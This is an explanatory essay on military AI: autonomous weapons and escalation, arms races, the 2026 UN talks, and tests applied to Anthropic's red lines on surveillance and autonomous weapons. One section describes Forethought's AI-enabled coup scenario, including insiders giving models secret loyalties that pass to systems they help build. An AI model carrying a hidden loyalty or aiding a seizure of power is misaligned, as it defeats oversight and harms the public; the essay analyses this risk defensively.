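This argument depends less on the drones' price than on their range and the defences against them. At $500 a drone, Aguirre's method still gives 100,000 deaths for $200 million, well within a small state's means. If walls, jamming and defensive drones stop nearly all the swarm, a low price doesn't help the attacker much. *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, a book chapter that its authors summarised on the EA Forum, also examines barriers and disincentives to using swarms. They think AI is much more likely to contribute to a global catastrophe through nuclear weapons.

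### Accidental escalation between automated forces

One route to catastrophe is a large war that nobody intends. In an example from *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, by Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues, an armed robot patrolling a disputed border mistakes warning shots for an attack. The robot returns fire. If the other side's defences are also automated, they fire back before an officer on either side has understood what happened. Each government then has to decide whether the other attacked deliberately.

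Aguirre thinks competition makes this worse. An army wants to know how its own weapons will behave, but an enemy who can predict them can exploit them. Each side therefore has a reason to make its weapons faster and less predictable, and both changes make it harder to call off a fight. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, considers integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications the most serious long-term risk of military AI.

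Aguirre compares this risk with the lives of the soldiers whom machines could replace. If a war between human armies kills *N* soldiers and has a probability *p* of turning into a nuclear war that kills *M* people, expected deaths are *N* + *pM*. If machines do the fighting, the soldiers survive but the probability of nuclear war rises to *q*, so expected deaths are *qM*. Automation therefore increases expected deaths whenever *q* − *p* is greater than *N*/*M*. (Aguirre's formula for the difference contains an algebra error that doesn't affect his conclusion.) If *N* is 50,000 and *M* is a billion, a rise of 0.005 percentage points in the probability of nuclear war would cancel the benefit.

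Bogosian thought machines would make some incidents spread faster, but he expected fewer incidents to become wars. A government can accept money for a wrecked robot more easily than for a dead soldier. An incident that spreads quickly also need not become a war, just as a stock-market "flash crash", in which trading programs set each other off, doesn't usually cause a recession. Fast automated defences might also deter a surprise attack, since the attacker couldn't count on slow human reactions.

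In his exchange with Aguirre, Bogosian estimated the benefit of automation. About 87,000 people a year were dying in wars involving states, and if automation cut that by a quarter, it would save some 650,000 lives over three decades. But he also suggested, as middle estimates, a 10% chance of nuclear war and 4 billion deaths if it happened, or 400 million expected deaths. If automation raised the chance of nuclear war by even a sixth of one per cent of its present level, the expected loss would exceed the lives saved. Bogosian accepted that nuclear escalation mattered more than some of the direct effects. Whether automation makes nuclear war slightly more or less likely remains in dispute, and neither of them had data on that.

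### Arms races that shorten testing

A government doesn't know how much AI will help its rival in a war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect governments to err on the side of spending, because overestimating the help wastes money but underestimating it might lose the war. The rival sees the spending and responds, which gives each side a reason to field new systems before its engineers know how they fail.

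The engineers need time because AI models can fail in places where nobody has tested them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon trained on data from many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe. Each round of adjustment improves its performance in Europe but may worsen it in the tropics, and nobody notices until the weapon is used in combat there. Because peacetime exercises reveal only some of these faults, the researchers also fear that governments will look for conflicts in which to test their weapons. The urgent-need waiver in the US directive already gives officials one way to move faster.

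People who fear losing control of much more capable AI have another reason to worry about such a race, because governments that get used to treating caution as a handicap may do the same with those later systems. Aguirre saw a treaty on autonomous weapons as practice for governing such systems, since it would require rivals to accept limits on a technology their armies want. He noted that many institutions working on AI rules leave out military questions to make agreement easier, so they get no practice with the hardest ones.

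Bogosian doubted that controlling autonomous weapons would teach people much about controlling advanced AI, since an earlier treaty banning some mines, a simple kind of autonomous weapon, didn't seem to him to have done so. He also argued that armed forces test carefully because their accidents kill their own people, and that universities and companies, not armies, do the leading research. The last point is less reassuring now than it was in 2019. In February 2026 Anthropic said that the Pentagon and other US security agencies were using Claude extensively, including for operational planning and cyber operations. A military race can now directly pressure the companies building the most capable models.

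### A leader who no longer needs soldiers

Autonomous weapons that obey whoever holds the command codes would remove a check on political power, which is that soldiers can refuse orders. If a president lost an election and ordered the army to dissolve parliament, people at every rank could refuse, and a soldier who saw others hesitate would have less to fear from hesitating too. *On AI Weapons* lists cases in which this mattered. Members of the armed forces broke with their governments during the Sudanese and Armenian revolutions, and in 2019 the Bolivian army and police pushed President Evo Morales out. Autonomous weapons of this kind would also not remove a leader they had helped to install.

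On this risk, Bogosian partly agreed with the people he criticised. He wanted the debate to focus less on accidents and more on who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle, which he thought was more important and more neglected. For the time being, he supported a rule that autonomous weapons must refuse to target their own country's people. But he wasn't sure that the weapons would help autocrats overall. Rebels could get AI too, heavy-handed automated policing might turn more people against the regime, and an air-defence robot can't guard a palace gate, as the gun crew it replaced could. Machines also wouldn't rape or loot, as soldiers have done in many mass killings.

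Forethought, a research non-profit in Oxford, gave the fullest account of this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in April 2025. They argue that anyone seizing power has until now needed the help of many people, whom AI could replace. They describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer to no one else. Someone inside an AI developer could give models a secret loyalty, which the models might pass on to the systems they help build, including military ones. Or a small group could keep for itself AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

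The second and third ways don't require a robot army at the start, so a ban on autonomous weapons would leave much of the danger in place. Forethought therefore recommends broader remedies. It says developers should train models to refuse to help with coups and let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties, and governments should make sure that no single person commands all the capable systems. The argument depends on AI much more capable than today's, and no coup of this kind has happened. But it doesn't require the AI to malfunction or have its own aims, which is why it appeals to people who doubt other AI takeover scenarios.

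Opponents of all military AI share part of this concern. Ray Acheson of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a peace group, told the UN that AI would never hesitate or challenge a commander. But in *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Acheson (2025) objects to war itself and treats a soldier's conscience as a limit on violence everywhere, while Forethought's writers value disobedience chiefly because it makes power hard to seize.

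### The case that the weapons save lives

People who defend autonomous weapons usually argue first that the weapons would spare soldiers from fighting. Opponents reply that safer wars are easier to start. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that replacing soldiers with machines makes it politically easier to start an offensive war. Bogosian, who wrote as a soldier, found this reasoning "a little bit gross", because it would also count against body armour and medics.

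He nevertheless tried to work out how many extra wars it would take to cancel the benefit. If half of those killed in a typical war are civilians, replacing every soldier on both sides with machines would halve the deaths per war, so the number of wars would have to more than double before total deaths rose. If civilians make up three quarters of the dead, an increase of more than a third would be enough. The civilian share of deaths varies widely between recent wars. By his count, it was 0.3% in the Falklands and between 73% and 84% in Kosovo.

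The calculation depends heavily on both armies being automated. When only the richer side has the machines, soldiers on the other side still die. For the Iraq War, Bogosian counts about 4,800 coalition deaths, 35,000 Iraqi combatants and 100,000 civilians. Replacing every coalition soldier would have prevented about 3% of those deaths, and if that made such wars even 4% more frequent, more people would die overall. Bogosian still didn't mind if machines made long stabilisation campaigns by Western forces easier to sustain, because he believed these campaigns do good at least half the time. A reader who thinks the Iraq War was a disaster will reject that premise and probably the conclusion too.

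Machines might also kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. They don't panic or take revenge, and an army needs them to tell friend from enemy for its own protection. Bogosian inferred that a weapon able to recognise enemy uniforms could also recognise civilian clothes. His inference is weaker where fighters don't wear uniforms, as in Gaza. In *The Future of War*, Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019) consider whether autonomous weapons could make war more ethical by making decisions within an ethical code written into their software. Building such a weapon depends on making it reliable, and an army could still leave the code out.

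### What divides the two sides, and the evidence from Ukraine

Aguirre and Bogosian both judge these weapons mainly by their expected effects, though Aguirre also thinks that letting a machine decide to kill is a deep moral error. Their larger disagreement is about facts. Aguirre expects automated forces to make great-power war more likely, attack to outpace defence, and military powers to accept at least a narrow treaty. Bogosian doubts all three. They also disagree about the burden of proof. Aguirre thinks the poor record of predictions about new weapons is a reason for caution, and that anyone who builds a new way of killing people has to show that it is lawful. A commenter on Aguirre's post put the burden on the campaigners, saying they hadn't shown that further legislation would work or do more good than harm.

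The war in Ukraine has tested some of these premises. A country under attack can make effective drones cheaply and in large numbers, as the figure of around $1,000 per Russian soldier killed suggests. The war has also brought autonomous systems to the battlefield. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Russia's Lancet, which reportedly finds targets with AI and then crashes into them, and Ukraine's Saker Scout. In 2020 Bogosian said that nobody seemed to be publicly developing anything like the drones in *Slaughterbots*. That would be harder to say now, although Ukraine's drones mostly attack soldiers and equipment under human direction and haven't carried out the massacre of a city that the film warned about. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), even activists against the weapons accept that armies have deployed autonomous strike drones only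 in select instances.

The war in Ukraine also supports the defenders' claim that autonomy can help a democracy to survive. In Operation Spiderweb, the drones could continue if the enemy jammed the radio link to their operators. An EA Forum commenter on Anthropic's statement thought fully autonomous weapons gave law-abiding countries no real battlefield advantage, because human reflexes are already about as good as they need to be, but reflexes don't help an operator whose link is jammed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, though his example does much less to support full autonomy.

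The war in Ukraine can't settle the other premises. Russia and Ukraine were already fighting, so their drones couldn't have started the war by accident, and neither government has tried to replace its army with machines that can't refuse an order. Bogosian's calculation assumes a war of robots against robots, but people are still the main targets in this one.

### Strategic measures and technical regulation

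Donors who accept the catastrophic argument may still not want to fund a treaty campaign. Christian Ruhl advised them to fund other work in Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, a version of which he posted on the EA Forum in May 2022. He thought the largest campaign groups concentrated on humanitarian harm and neglected the effects on nuclear stability and great-power war, and that a formal ban wasn't the most achievable solution. He recommended research on these strategic risks and confidence-building measures, limited steps rivals take to avoid misreading each other. He wanted talks to start with the few states most likely to build the weapons.

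Founders Pledge paid for dialogues between American and Chinese experts on AI, and later pointed to Presidents Biden and Xi's public resolution to keep humans in control of nuclear launches as a result. It is encouraging that the agreement followed the dialogues, but this doesn't show that they caused it. The agreement also doesn't cover AI that advises the people deciding whether to launch.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who include a researcher at the US Army War College, made a different proposal in 2025. They wanted rules that depend on how a system works, and they would apply extra oversight to any military system that meets two criteria:

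1. It can't function without machine learning, and the machine learning brings risks of its own, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar places, escalating unpredictably or getting worse after deployment.
2. At least one capability that needs machine learning contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a person supervises it.

They call these systems "AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems", a confusing name because the second criterion includes software that only advises. Their examples include Lavender and Project Maven. The definition doesn't cover the older Harpy drone, which follows simple and predictable rules. By contrast, a ban on autonomous weapons could cover the Harpy but would miss decision-support systems such as Lavender.

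The proposal also differs from a ban by letting states keep most of the systems it covers, provided the systems pass tests agreed through a voluntary international consortium. The tests would measure how a system performs under stress and in unfamiliar conditions, and the consortium would revise them as the technology changed. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would still prohibit AI outright from making decisions to launch nuclear weapons, even under human supervision, and from commanding human soldiers. They also want governments to clarify when a civilian data centre or model becomes a lawful military target, and universities and companies to declare their military funding.

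In slides for their 2024 paper, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues explained why they didn't seek a complete ban. They would have preferred a world without killer robots, but too many already existed and armies found them too useful to give up. They observed that the weapons states agree to ban tend to be both inhumane and not very effective.

The proposal's main advantage over the 2015 letter is that it covers decision-support systems, which make up most of the military AI on the public record. Its main weakness is enforcement. Membership would be voluntary, and each government would test its own weapons with its own staff. The consortium might coordinate audits, but a state that wanted to hide a bad result could probably do so. The phrase "some degree of autonomy" also leaves room to dispute whether any particular system is covered. Acheson's group would reject the whole approach, because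 it considers a ban on all military AI the only responsible policy.

### The UN talks in late 2026

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers but has no protocol on autonomous weapons. On 4 September 2026, the convention's expert group agreed by consensus on a final report that lists elements for a future instrument but leaves its legal form open, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The following month, 163 states in the UN General Assembly backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

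The convention's review conference, held every five years, met in Geneva from 16 November. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked it for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) sets out their request. The three groups spoke of "existential dangers", much as the safety campaigners do. The Future of Life Institute has long asked for something similar. In 2020 Aguirre wanted states to first ban small weapons that target people, leave missile defences alone, negotiate over everything in between, and agree on rules for tracking and human control of whatever stayed legal.

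Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the convention decides by consensus. Some formal sessions were also cancelled because Russia objected to procedure. According to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol. Ukraine relies on drones to defend itself and evidently didn't regard such a protocol as disarmament.

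The talks ended on 21 November, when the member states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but didn't commit to making it binding. The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called this an important achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told reporters that the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse, while Tegmark complained that states had settled for talking about the weapons "for the 14th year". Some observers and former military officials want governments to prepare for negotiations outside the convention, where a single state couldn't block a treaty. However, the states that opposed binding rules in Geneva could refuse to join that treaty. Since the convention deals with armed conflict, even a strong protocol under it probably wouldn't stop a leader from using autonomous weapons against protesters at home.

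## Tests for judging a military use

People can object to a military use of AI without expecting a catastrophe. They may believe it is illegal, or that the software makes too many mistakes, or they may refuse to help anyone kill. Speakers often give several of these reasons together, which makes it hard to tell what would change their minds. Most of the arguments apply one or more of five tests:

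1. Legality. A use passes if the law that binds the armed force or agency permits it.
2. Reliability. A use passes if the system, in the conditions where people will rely on it, makes few enough errors to meet a limit set beforehand.
3. Human control. A use passes if a person makes the important decision, with enough time, information and authority to decide otherwise.
4. Civil liberties. A use passes if it leaves people free to speak, meet and oppose a government without the state watching them all.
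5. Participation in killing. A use passes if the person asked to help can accept a share of the responsibility for the deaths it may cause.

Five cases show that the tests give different answers for the same use. A warship's computer shoots down an incoming missile. An officer spends a few seconds approving each target on a list ranked by software. An agency runs a language model over phone-location records it bought from data brokers. Another agency uses a model to search the messages of people abroad. A headquarters uses a model to help plan a raid.

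### Legality

The Pentagon relies mainly on the legal test. *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, by Dorsey, Schwarz and three other scholars of law, ethics and engineering, summarises the Pentagon's position as being that if domestic and international law allow a use, a private company shouldn't override that judgement. The scholars reply that this doesn't settle who interprets the law when the Pentagon and a company disagree about what it means. They add that little law deals specifically with military AI, and that the United States has opposed making more.

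Missile interception passes these tests easily because the target is a weapon, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons exempts some supervised defensive systems from senior review. A target list that an officer approves in seconds is harder to judge, because its legality depends on what the officer can establish about each target in that time.

*All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers who consulted an expert in national security law, is a useful guide to surveillance. They conclude that US law permits both targeted and mass surveillance of foreigners in their own countries, partly because courts have declined to hear cases that would test the president's claimed powers. Roughly, an agency may not set out to collect the communications of the whole American population, but it may keep what it picks up incidentally. If it taps an undersea cable to look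 for al-Qaeda messages and also gets data on millions of Americans, it can store all of it and later search it for particular people. According to the post, the government uses the term "mass domestic surveillance" only for searching all the stored data at once. By that definition, an official could truthfully deny mass surveillance while the agency holds data on most of the country.

Agencies can avoid much of this by buying data. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* describes two Supreme Court rulings on location records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court held that the government needed a warrant to compel a phone company to hand over seven days of a customer's past locations. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), it extended that reasoning to much shorter periods, since even a brief record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally.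 Agencies maintain that these rulings cover only data they compel a company to produce, and that they need no warrant for data they buy. The Astral Codex Ten writers, by contrast, treat the 2018 ruling as an exception to the government's freedom to use purchased data.

These purchases are already happening. In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. The Pentagon doesn't count such purchases as mass domestic surveillance.

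Operational planning raises two legal questions, whether the plan obeys the rules on how to fight and whether the country may use force at all. Staff officers could follow every rule about civilians and still be planning an illegal invasion. A supplier that permits "any lawful use" has to trust the customer on both questions.

The customer can also change some of the rules. As far as the Astral Codex Ten writers know, only Pentagon policy deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. The current directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the US government has said that the meaning of "appropriate" varies with the weapon and the circumstances.

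### Reliability

People need a stated purpose and an agreed threshold of risk to judge a system's reliability, and AI Now asks for both. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of AI Now, describes how engineers normally provide them for defence systems and other systems whose failure can kill.

The process starts with elected representatives, regulators and the public deciding how much harm they will tolerate from a technology. Khlaaf and West take this idea from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk people accept in daily life. He thought a technologist's role in a democracy should end with measuring the risk.

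Engineers then turn the tolerated harm into a numerical threshold. One common scale has four "safety integrity levels". At the lowest level, a safety function may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and at the highest, between 0.001% and 0.01%.

The next step is to identify what could go wrong in the intended use. In a fault tree analysis, for instance, engineers start from an accident, such as a strike on an ambulance, and work backwards through the failures that could combine to cause it. They verify that the system meets its safety specification, and validate that it does its intended job where people will use it, without unacceptable risk. The armed forces test the system in simulations, war games and live exercises, and continue testing after deployment. The safety case then brings this evidence together.

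AI developers more often rely on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output and the developer then adjusts its safeguards. Khlaaf and West argue that this can't replace the engineering process, because the testers aren't measuring against a specified use or a threshold. Testers who spend a month asking a model for bomb-making instructions, and are refused every time, still don't know how often it mistranslates an intercepted phone call. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for how it will fly, rather than certifying vehicles in general. Khlaaf and West think the nearest engineering equivalent of red-teaming is stress-testing with unusual inputs, which is one part of verification. Red-teaming can expose faults that nobody had thought to look for, but it doesn't show how many remain.

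They add that the safeguards developers build after red-teaming have proved easy to break. In a remark republished by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf doubted that companies that cannot protect their systems in benign cases could protect them in "complex military and surveillance operations".

Missile interception suits this process best of the five cases, because engineers can define the task narrowly and test the system by firing practice missiles at it. Those tests wouldn't be evidence about a general-purpose language model added to the same ship. Anthropic has apparently accepted missile defence as a use, since its court complaint cites an NBC News article whose headline says so.

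Targeting is harder to test because errors build up from one step to the next. Khlaaf and West say that Israeli forces used faulty machine transcription and translation of intercepted calls to help identify targets in Gaza, although language models are less accurate outside English and especially poor in Arabic. Another program estimated how many civilians were near a target by counting phones connected to local cell towers. It missed people whose phones were switched off and children who had none. An officer who sees only the final recommendation can't tell which of these errors went into it. The weakness in Arabic also affects surveillance of foreigners. In operational planning, it is hard even to say what counts as an error, because no two raids are alike and experienced officers disagree about the best plan.

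Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as the threshold because AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people. That is a good reason not to rely on one average error rate, but a very strict standard for the software alone could leave a worse human method in use.

For the purchased data, the number of errors depends heavily on how rare the targets are. In a hypothetical country of 330 million people, 3,300 are planning attacks. A model searches everyone's records and is wrong about 1% of the guilty and 1% of the innocent.

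- It correctly flags 99% of the 3,300 plotters, or 3,267 people, and misses 33.
- It wrongly flags 1% of the other 329,996,700 people, or about 3.3 million.

The model classifies 99% of the population correctly, but only about one in 1,000 of the people it flags is a plotter. Spending ten minutes on each flag would take analysts about 550,000 hours, a year's work for roughly 275 people. If the error rate were a hundred times lower, at 0.01%, the model would still flag about 33,000 innocent people, ten for every plotter.

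With the same 1% error rate, the missile defence would produce few false alarms during an attack, because most of the fast objects heading for the ship really are missiles.

### Human control

Missile interception fails the strictest version of this test because a person may not have time to judge each incoming missile. The Astral Codex Ten writers still consider some naval missile defences clearly appropriate today. They worry about removing people from the decision mainly because machines make inexplicable mistakes with lethal force and because soldiers can refuse an illegal order. Both worries are less serious when a ship's system shoots at a missile than when a weapon targets people.

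The target list formally passes, since an officer approves every attack, but the officer may have no real control. If he has time to see only a name and a score, he can't discover that the name is wrong. People also tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when they have reason to doubt it, a habit called automation bias. The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, argues that loose contract terms encourage this habit, because fewer and fewer operators feel obliged to form their own view.

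The same group also presents the Pentagon's argument that combat changes quickly, people can take in only so much in real time, and commanders can't predict which restrictions will hinder them. It says that in Ukraine, systems that use AI to find and strike targets engage them at three to four times the rate achieved without AI. That figure measures how often a force attacks, but not how many of the targets were the right ones.

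The Harpy drone counts as fully autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, although the group claims that no fully autonomous weapons exist yet. Writers who agree about what a weapon does may therefore disagree about whether it is "fully autonomous", and so about whether a ban or contract clause covers it.

Surveillance decisions are spread over several steps, with no single decisive moment like the firing of a missile. A model flags someone, an analyst reads the flag, and another official may put the person on a watchlist. Just Security points out that the analyst may fear blame for ignoring a correct warning more than for acting on a false one. An agency with millions of flags to review would also be tempted to let the software select which ones a person ever sees.

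Planning staff usually have hours or days, so they can check a model's work and reject it. They have less control if the model also chose which options to show them, because they may never see the best plan.

### Civil liberties

A perfectly accurate system could still fail this test. In the invented example, it would find all 3,300 plotters and flag nobody else, but the government would still have searched records of everyone's movements and could use the same records to find its critics.

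Intelligence agencies combined purchased data long before language models. Just Security explains that the older tools mostly matched records that shared an identifier, such as a phone number. A language model can sometimes identify the writer of an anonymous post from its style and content, and can infer political views the writer never states. An analyst could also ask for everyone with a given trait, such as being likely to attend a protest against immigration raids. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical model that reads all the messages in a large database and gives each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. It argues that cost has been the best protection until now, because nobody could afford to read everything.

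During the Vietnam War, the US Army had some 1,500 agents watch civil rights organisations, anti-war demonstrators and women's groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. An AI model would let a much smaller staff keep files on many more people.

The protections are mostly internal. Under a 2024 government framework, agencies should take more care with sensitive purchased data, but each agency decides what is sensitive. In June 2026 the Trump administration replaced President Biden's rules on national security AI with a memorandum that includes a promise to respect civil liberties but no explanation of how agencies should do so.

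Missile interception raises no significant civil liberties problem. Operational planning raises one if the operation is domestic. In 2025 President Trump sent more than 8,000 National Guard troops and marines to six American cities to police protests, and a model that helps plan a raid abroad could also help plan such a deployment. A target list may depend on earlier surveillance of a whole population, as Lavender's did in Gaza, according to the officers. Surveillance of foreigners fails the test if their liberties count as much as those of citizens, which is disputed.

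### Whether one may help to kill

A system can pass the first four tests and still be used to kill. The law of war lets soldiers kill enemy fighters, a reliable weapon kills the people its users meant to kill, and an officer may approve a strike after an hour's thought. Someone who believes killing in war is always wrong will reject such a system. Acheson's peace group comes close to this position when it calls for a ban on all military AI.

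People who accept some wars have to consider which war their work supports and how directly it contributes to deaths. Shooting down a missile saves the people it was about to hit, though leaders with a good missile shield may also feel safer starting a war. A model that ranks targets contributes to deaths more directly than one that plans fuel deliveries for a raid, but the raid may not happen without fuel.

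Surveillance can contribute to killing too. Michael Hayden, who had run the National Security Agency and the CIA, said that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning data such as who called whom and when. Just Security takes this as an apparent reference to some of the Obama administration's drone strikes. Searching foreigners' call records may therefore be a step towards killing some of them. The purchased records of Americans are much less likely to lead to a strike, so someone worried only about killing might accept work on those records and refuse work on foreigners' records, while someone worried only about American civil liberties would do the opposite.

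An engineer can reject a project under this test for personal reasons without asking anyone to prohibit it. He might believe that a war is just and still not want to build the targeting software, however well engineered it was.

### Amodei's statement as an argument

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) uses several of these tests to explain Anthropic's two red lines. Amodei, the company's chief executive, released it two days before the strikes on Iran. He begins by answering the question about killing. He believes in using AI to defend the United States and other democracies, and says Anthropic has never objected to a particular military operation. He lists operational planning among Claude's current uses and supports lawful foreign intelligence work. So he lets the government decide whether a given war is justified.

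He opposes mass domestic surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a full picture of any person's life, and can do so for everyone. He considers this incompatible with democratic values. He says it is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI, so he doesn't accept legality as a sufficient reason to help. A more accurate model wouldn't weaken this objection, and would probably strengthen it.

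The claim about the law is open to challenge. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, and the Senate didn't take it up. A Pentagon official could point out that Congress therefore knew about the practice and chose to leave it legal, although many members may not have foreseen what AI would add. But Amodei's argument doesn't depend on the claim, since someone can refuse to do something that Congress has knowingly allowed.

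He opposes using fully autonomous weapons today. The most advanced AI systems, he writes, "are simply not reliable enough" to select and attack targets by themselves, and Anthropic won't knowingly supply a product that endangers American soldiers and civilians. He says the company offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon didn't accept. He adds that without proper oversight, the weapons can't be trusted to show the judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails don't exist yet. But he thinks fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company is "not categorically against" them.

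A commenter on an EA Forum repost of the statement thought it odd that one red line was a moral conviction and the other "a 'not wrong but early' thing about reliability". The commenter took Amodei to mean that Anthropic would be happy to power such weapons once they were reliable, and worried that some of its employees and some signatories of an open letter on the dispute hadn't noticed this.

The commenter is right that the objection could stop applying, but better software alone wouldn't remove it. In an interview with CBS News, Amodei treated oversight as a separate problem that arises when a large army of drones can operate without human soldiers making the decisions. More dependable drones would be even more useful to a leader seizing power, so ensuring oversight would take laws and institutions.

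The statement doesn't describe those institutions or specify an acceptable error rate. Khlaaf and West would say it therefore lacks the threshold a reliability claim needs. Anthropic could decide next year that the systems had become good enough, and outsiders would have no agreed standard for checking that decision.

Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in March, mixes the tests further. It objects to mass surveillance partly because AI makes more mistakes than older methods and magnifies the effects of those mistakes, and it says both restrictions "simply reflect what Anthropic knows to be true about Claude's limitations". In February, Amodei had said only that "some uses" were beyond today's technology, and he had treated surveillance as a threat to democracy. The lawyers may have thought a company would sound more credible on its own product's flaws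 than on political philosophy. But if mistakes were the main problem with surveillance, a more accurate model could solve it.

The reliability argument also extends further than Amodei takes it. If a model is too unpredictable to choose a target by itself, it is just as unpredictable when it ranks a hundred targets for an officer. Amodei can allow the ranking only if he expects the officer to catch the mistakes.

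### The limit to Americans

Another EA Forum reader asked whether Anthropic thought mass surveillance of non-Americans was "just fine". As a non-American, the reader felt uneasy and thought liberal democracies should oppose mass surveillance in general. Someone who replied also opposed it regardless of nationality and did not defend the limit itself, but was frustrated that Anthropic's critics so often ignored the hard trade-offs the company faces.

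The company set the limit deliberately. It says in its complaint that its ordinary usage policy forbids using Claude to analyse lawfully collected foreign intelligence, but that an addendum for government customers allows it.

*AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, by the information-law scholar Kristina Irion (2026), makes the fullest case against protecting only Americans. The companies in the dispute debated only the surveillance of Americans, not mass surveillance in general. US constitutional protection doesn't limit the interception of foreigners' communications abroad, and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Executive Order 12333 expressly allow it. In 2009 Irion had argued that if the law permits such surveillance, people should assume the intelligence services carry it out. Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013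 supported her. A contract that protects only Americans repeats the division in US law and leaves everyone else exposed to a far more capable surveillance tool.

She doesn't think better contracts would solve this. She wants binding international rules that make states respect the privacy of digital communications when they use AI, and a narrower exception for national security. She also thinks the European Union should insist that the United States protect Europeans' data as well as its own citizens'. The United States has avoided enforceable commitments of this kind, so her proposal would probably take years, and Washington could refuse. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* similarly complains that AI companies with customers worldwide treat the non-American ones as "acceptable collateral".

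The limit has a reasonable defence. A government has most power over the people who live under it, because it can arrest and prosecute them and interfere with their elections. Surveillance at home therefore threatens citizens' ability to correct or replace their rulers. Spying abroad can also warn a democracy of an attack, and its rivals won't stop spying just because an American company disapproves.

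This defence works better for targeted spying than for mass surveillance. Anthropic could help search the messages of a foreign general or a suspected terrorist cell and still refuse to help build files on the whole population of another country. Foreigners also can't vote against the government watching them, and by Hayden's account the data may get some of them killed.

The limit may not fully protect Americans either. Foreign intelligence programmes also collect the messages of Americans who talk to people abroad. According to Just Security, the FBI has repeatedly broken the rules on searching one such database, and language models weaken the procedures meant to protect the Americans in it. It is also unclear whether the limit protects foreigners living in the United States. Amodei's word "domestic" seems to cover them, but the complaint uses the terms "Americans" and "U.S. persons", and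 the latter is a legal category that includes permanent residents but not every visitor or migrant. Maddy Batt of Tech Justice Law, a legal non-profit, said in the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026) that Anthropic's limits permit mass surveillance of non-citizens in the country.

### Civilians and semi-autonomous targeting

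Batt's group and three others filed a brief in Anthropic's lawsuit in March 2026, supporting neither the company nor the Pentagon. A fifth group joined the June version, Tech Justice Law Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations* (2026). That version leaves surveillance aside and focuses on target lists that a person approves. The groups call this use semi-autonomous and argue that both parties have ignored the harm it already does.

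The groups' argument begins with the law of war, which requires somebody to establish before an attack that it is necessary and to apply the rules on military targets and excessive civilian harm. They say AI has cut the time between identifying a target and killing it from days or weeks to seconds, which is too fast for anyone to make these judgements. They cite a study in which 39 of 40 participants followed a faulty automated recommendation even though they could have checked it. They also cite a report that the US targeting system writes its own legal justification for each strike it recommends, which could make an officer less likely to think through whether the strike is legal.

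The groups argue that proper checks would probably use up much of the time AI saved, so the Pentagon can have the speed it wants only by skipping them. They conclude that the use is illegal whether or not it respects Anthropic's red lines, and that a permissive usage policy could be evidence that the company was complicit in war crimes.

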